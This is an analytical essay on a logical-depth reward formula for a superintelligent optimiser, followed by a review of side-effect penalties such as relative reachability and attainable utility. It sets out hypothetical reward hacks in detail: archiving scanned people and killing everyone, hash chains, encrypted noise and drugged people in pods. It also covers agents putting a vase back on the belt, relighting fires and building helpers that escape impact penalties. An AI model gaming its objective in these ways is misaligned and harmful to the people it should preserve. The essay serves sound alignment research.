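Suppose present humanity (h) has a depth of 100 units, and two possible futures each have a depth of 150. In the first, human history has continued, so a program that starts from h needs only 50 more units. In the second, nothing human remains, so the program needs all 150 units even if it starts from h.

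| Formula | Human history continues | Nothing human remains |
|---|---|---|
| D(u/h) / D(u) | 0.33 | 1 |
| (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | 1 | 1.67 |
| D(u) − D(u/h) | 100 | 0 |

The first two formulas give the higher reward for wiping people out. Only the difference ranks the futures as the author intended, and the author described it as "like the opposite of what I originally proposed".

### The argument for the difference

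*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* presents the revised objective, g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h), with this argument:

1. Treat change in the universe as computation. The laws of nature are the computer, and the initial data are the program.
2. Humanity today is then the state that some of these processes have reached. Human values and the ways people revise them are among the processes.
3. Take two possible futures. In Q, the human processes run on for a couple of thousand years. In R, crystals cover the Earth and turn sunlight into grey goo (self-copying machines), which spreads through the galaxy.
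4. Compare Q and R at moments when both have the same depth. The first term of g is then equal, so the future with the smaller D(u/h) wins.
5. In R, the goo has overwritten everything human. Knowing h doesn't speed up the computation, D(u/h) equals D(u), and g is zero.
6. In Q, the fastest route is to pick up the human processes where they left off. D(u/h) is well below D(u), so g is higher.

The post claims only that g would keep humanity in existence, and treats making the future pleasant as a separate problem. It also suggests a variant, g\*, that averages over many programs instead of using the fastest. This variant would slightly favour futures that continue any process already under way in h, including the process of working out what people would want if they knew more.

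One commenter disputed step 5, arguing that R also continues human history because humanity built the optimiser that produced the goo. The author replied that h lowers D(u/h) only if going through humanity is the most efficient way to compute R, which is a fair reading of the definition.

A larger gap is that the argument compares only two futures. It shows that g scores Q higher than R, but an optimiser will search every possible u for the highest score. Another commenter pointed out that the formula also gives no guidance in small matters, such as whether someone stubs a toe in the next minute. A designer therefore couldn't test it on a weak agent by checking whether people's lives improve.

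### Scanning everyone and killing them

In the discussion of the first formula, a commenter asked why the optimiser wouldn't scan every brain, store the scans on a hard drive in a secure facility and kill everyone. The author answered that starting afresh would waste the computation humanity had done. But an optimiser that keeps the scans doesn't waste that computation. The author also compared a measure that protects humanity until later to freezing patients until doctors find a cure, and thought this would still count as maintaining human existence.

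The objection came up again after the revision, with the example of an optimiser that puts some people in stasis pods and then superheats the moon to increase g. The author replied, correctly, that heat adds entropy and not depth, but then strengthened the objection by suggesting frozen humanity plus "fractal grey goo", for which D(u/h) would be about D(u) − D(h). Substituting this into the formula gives g = D(h).

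Nobody in the discussion asked what a plain copy of h would score, or whether anything could score higher. The following reasoning is this report's own and uses only the definitions.

- *The copy.* If u is just a copy of h, then D(u) is D(h). With h as input, a program can print u by copying it, which takes almost no time. So g is about D(h).
- *The limit.* Take the fastest program for h and follow it with the fastest program that turns h into u. Together they print u in the time D(h) + D(u/h). Unless the two programs overlap so much that one can compress the combination, D(u) can't exceed this total. Subtracting D(u/h) from both sides leaves g(u) ≤ D(h), approximately.

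The copy therefore earns close to the maximum possible reward. The author had written a rough version of the same inequality during the first discussion but did not draw this conclusion from it.

In the example with a depth of 100, a flourishing future scores 100, and so does one in which everyone is dead and archived on a hard drive. A future would score less if it had moved so far from the present that some route around h was faster. Bennett showed with a cellular automaton that simple processes can produce structures of growing complexity, but g gives no credit for growth beyond h. An optimiser with this goal would be indifferent between keeping people alive and archiving them. Since living people use resources and might damage the archive, any secondary consideration would favour archiving them.

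The copy must be in a readable form, however. The shortest program for h is incompressible and therefore shallow, so an archive compressed to that length would earn nothing under g, though it would earn the full reward under mutual information. This requirement doesn't hinder the agent, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program. A PNG file decompresses quickly, so by the slow growth law it keeps its depth.

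### People as computer parts, and messages in noise

A commenter called Manfred suggested a future that has living people in it but is no better. The optimiser could train people to carry out the steps of a huge computation. The author replied that the results might be deep, but not because people had produced them, and contrasted this with a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth. The author then also wondered whether the formula captured the intuition.

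The dispute matters less under g than it seems to. If the people are still present and recognisable, both worlds contain something close to h, so both score about D(h).

Manfred's other objection used a one-time pad, a random string that a sender combines with a message bit by bit so that only someone with the same string can read it. Suppose h includes a million random bits. The agent computes the earlier hash record, which has a depth of billions of steps, and encrypts it using those bits as the pad. Without h, the result is noise, and a program that contains it can print it in about a million steps. With h, that program can be compressed to about 4,300 bits, so it no longer counts, and the fastest remaining program has to run the hash chain.

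D(u/h) is then thousands of times larger than D(u), although the author had expected the ratio to lie between 0 and 1. The agent could therefore maximise the original reward with what looks like static. The author replied that an incompressible h can't affect the running time because a program can ignore it, but h also determines which programs count as incompressible. The author added that a description of humanity is deep and not random. But it would also contain an enormous amount of accidental detail, such as the ridges of eight billion people's fingerprints, and the agent could use that as its pad.

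The change of sign removes this exploit. Under g, the encrypted record scores a million minus several billion, far worse than a blank field.

### Hashing humanity

The best-known objection to the revised formula came from a commenter, who said the optimiser would hash h repeatedly and fill the universe with copies of the result. Cryptographers use the same technique, called key stretching, to slow down password guessing. Someone who knows h can compute the result, but apparently nobody else can.

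The author replied that hashing once and tiling would give the universe a limited depth, and another participant answered that the optimiser could keep hashing instead of tiling. Neither checked the proposal against the definition of D. The check below is again an inference from that definition.

Suppose the agent hashes h down to 256 bits and uses the result to seed the same hash record. With h, a program needs about 3.9 billion steps to produce the record. Without h, a program can contain the 256-bit hash and run the same chain in about as many steps. Compressing the hash can save at most 256 bits, so this program counts at any significance level above 256 bits. D(u) and D(u/h) are therefore practically equal, and g is close to zero. The objection fails as stated because everything after the first hash depends on those 256 bits rather than on humanity.

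The agent can repair it by feeding the whole of h into every step:

next state = hash(previous state, h).

A program without h now has to compute h before it can start the chain, so D(u) is about D(h) plus the length of the chain, while D(u/h) is just the length of the chain. The difference is D(h), the same as for a plain copy. The record must also hold more bits than K(h), because a shorter record is effectively random, so a program can print it directly and g falls far below zero.

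So hashing never does better than copying. But one commenter had objected more cautiously that a state can be easy to compute from h without using any interesting features of h. The repaired chain confirms this, since it would work equally well with any other data of the same depth.

The table applies the exact measures to the test cases, with the archive added.

| What is on the plot later | K(u\|h) | K(h) − K(h\|u) | D(u) − D(u/h) |
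|---|---|---|---|
| Blank field | a few dozen bits | 0 | about 0 |
| Field of noise | about 1,000,000 bits | 0 | about 0 |
| Pseudorandom output | at most about 4,300 bits | about 0 | about 0 |
| Living forest, some time later | the changes since h | whatever the changes have not erased | at most about D(h) |
| Fabricated pattern made without h | at most the length of its program | about 0 | about 0 |
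| Exact copy of h, forest felled | a few dozen bits | 585,000 bits | about D(h) |

### Who writes h?

The commenter VAuroch objected that programmers would have to supply h before switching the optimiser on. If they could work out everything needed to fully specify humanity, they would already be a good part of the way to specifying human values.

The author's answer was to include anything that might matter: DNA, neural architecture, technology, culture, perhaps the entire historical record. The author argued that human values must be in there somewhere, even if nobody can point to them, and that people could correct omissions later if the optimiser's power grew slowly. The discussion raised two objections. The first was that nobody can be certain h contains everything important without also knowing that it contains everything unimportant. The second was that people would catch only obvious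 errors, because they would have no better version to check against.

Another mistake in the answer is to treat storing values as the same as using them. A library contains a lot of information about what people want, but g measures only how much computing time h saves, so it counts a tax record in the same way as a moral code.

Another commenter asked why a designer who has h shouldn't simply make the reward "do not let h cease to exist". The author conceded that if a designer could program in "keep humanity alive", the whole derivation might be unnecessary. Depth does define ceasing to exist, but under that definition a hard drive would count as keeping humanity in existence.

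### Penalising changes in what the agent can still do

AI safety researchers have also used reference states, but to discourage side effects. They give the agent an ordinary task, measure side effects by comparing the world with a baseline, and subtract a penalty for them from its reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, base the penalty on which states the agent can still reach. A state N steps away has a reachability of γᴺ, where γ is 1 or just below it, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all possible states, compared with the baseline, and gains for some states don't offset losses for others.

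Suppose a robot is in a house with three rooms and one vase, which may be intact or broken, so there are six possible states. If γ is 1 and the vase is intact, the robot can reach all six. Walking into another room incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk back. Breaking the vase puts three states out of reach, so the penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. With two vases there are twelve states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both. A robot that has broken one vase therefore still has an incentive to spare the other. If the penalty depended only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, breaking the second vase would not increase it.

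Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

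Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scaled and then subtracted from the reward for the task. If felling a tree lowers the agent's ability to earn one auxiliary reward from 10 to 4 and raises it from 3 to 5 for another, the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. Because gains count as well as losses, this also discourages an agent from building machinery that would make it more powerful.

A penalty based on random goals can register damage without a list of valuable things, because many different goals become harder to reach when the agent wrecks its surroundings or lets someone switch it off. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty did their tasks and avoided side effects that the designers had not named.

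*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the closest experiment to preserving a structure. It uses SafeLife, a set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells persist, move or die. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns, and a careless agent destroys others along the way. With a penalty based on a single randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many of these side effects, though its performance fell modestly. The patterns were valuable only because the researchers chose to count damage to them, and the penalty did not refer to them.

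### The starting state or the state without the agent

Both penalties need a baseline, and each obvious choice makes the agent do something strange.

One choice of reference state is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a conveyor belt carrying a plate of sushi to a hungry person. The agent's task was to walk to a goal, which didn't require touching the belt. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach the states that contain it. An agent rewarded by comparison with the starting state therefore takes the sushi off the belt. In a forest, the same agent would have a reason to stop old trees from falling and seedlings from replacing them. Among people, it would have a reason to prevent deaths, births and changes of mind.

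The alternative, an inaction baseline, compares the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But in another test, the belt carried a vase towards its end, where it would fall and break, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, so that the world would match the one in which it had never acted. An agent told to put out a forest fire might likewise relight it after collecting the reward.

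Their solution, the stepwise baseline, builds on Turner's work and compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the fire is out, doing nothing leaves the forest standing, so relighting the fire would incur a penalty.

| Baseline | Natural change in the forest | After the agent has put out a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent has a reason to block it | The agent leaves the forest standing |
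| No action since the start | The agent leaves it alone | The agent has a reason to relight the fire |
| No action from now on | The agent leaves it alone | The agent leaves the forest standing |

The stepwise baseline also has problems. Some damage appears only later, so the designer has to simulate an action's consequences before judging it. The agent also loses a useful incentive to clean up. If it opens a floodgate to let a boat through, it is penalized for the coming flood when it opens the gate. A moment later, the baseline includes the flood, so closing the gate counts as a new departure.

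*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this brings back the sushi problem, because a future task might need the sushi. The reward therefore counts only tasks that would also have been possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), Stuart Armstrong described another weakness. An agent can build a helper that the penalty does not restrain, and the helper can keep the original agent's abilities near the baseline while it changes everything else.

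Under either penalty, an archive doesn't make up for destroying the original if the agent can't restore it. If such an agent fells a forest, the forest counts as unreachable even if the agent has kept scans of it. But reachability depends on the agent's abilities, and none of the grid-world agents could rebuild what they broke. Suppose an agent can regrow the forest from its scans in a year, and γ is 0.9999 per day. The forest's reachability is then 0.964, so the penalty for felling it is less than 4 per cent of the penalty for losing it forever. If γ is 0.99 per day, the figure is over 97 per cent. By the same formula, an agent that could quickly rebuild people from scans could receive only a small penalty for killing everyone, though the papers don't discuss this case.

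### Place, function and process

If the reward measures only whether the information about a forest survives, an archive of that information can score as well as the forest. To exclude the archive, the designer has to make the reward also depend on where the structure is, what it does or how it came to be there. The tests below are one way to sort these possibilities and don't come from any of the papers.

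| What the agent leaves behind | Information about h survives | Same structure in the same place | Does what the forest did | Grew from the forest by its own processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on a disk, trees felled | yes | no | no | no |
| The forest, frozen solid | yes | yes | no | no |
| Machines that clean the air and house the birds | no | no | partly | no |
| A replica built from scans | yes | yes | yes | no |
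| The forest left alone for a century | partly | partly | yes | yes |

A test of place rules out the hard drive but not the freezer, and a strict version penalises a forest for growing. A test of function rules out the freezer, but the designer has to list the functions, and the agent can satisfy the list by supplying each one by other means. Only a test of process rules out the replica. Whether the replica should be ruled out is debatable for a forest, but few people would accept an exact replica of themselves as compensation for being killed.

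A process is also the hardest of these to specify. The designer needs a model of how the forest would develop without interference, which is the inaction baseline again, and must decide how much interference to allow. An agent allowed none can't put out a fire, but one allowed to do whatever keeps the process going may fence off the forest, or isolate people in a similar way.

*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* drew an objection of this kind. A commenter imagined people kept drugged in pods while screens fed them selected information, because human freedom would be inefficient. The people's hearts still beat and their brains still compute, so in a biological sense the process that produced h continues. The author replied that human choices are among the most computationally complex things people do, so a reward for depth should favour freedom, but conceded that the post hadn't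 argued for this. A designer who wants people to keep making their own choices would have to name that process in the reward, because a scan of humanity doesn't distinguish it from other processes.
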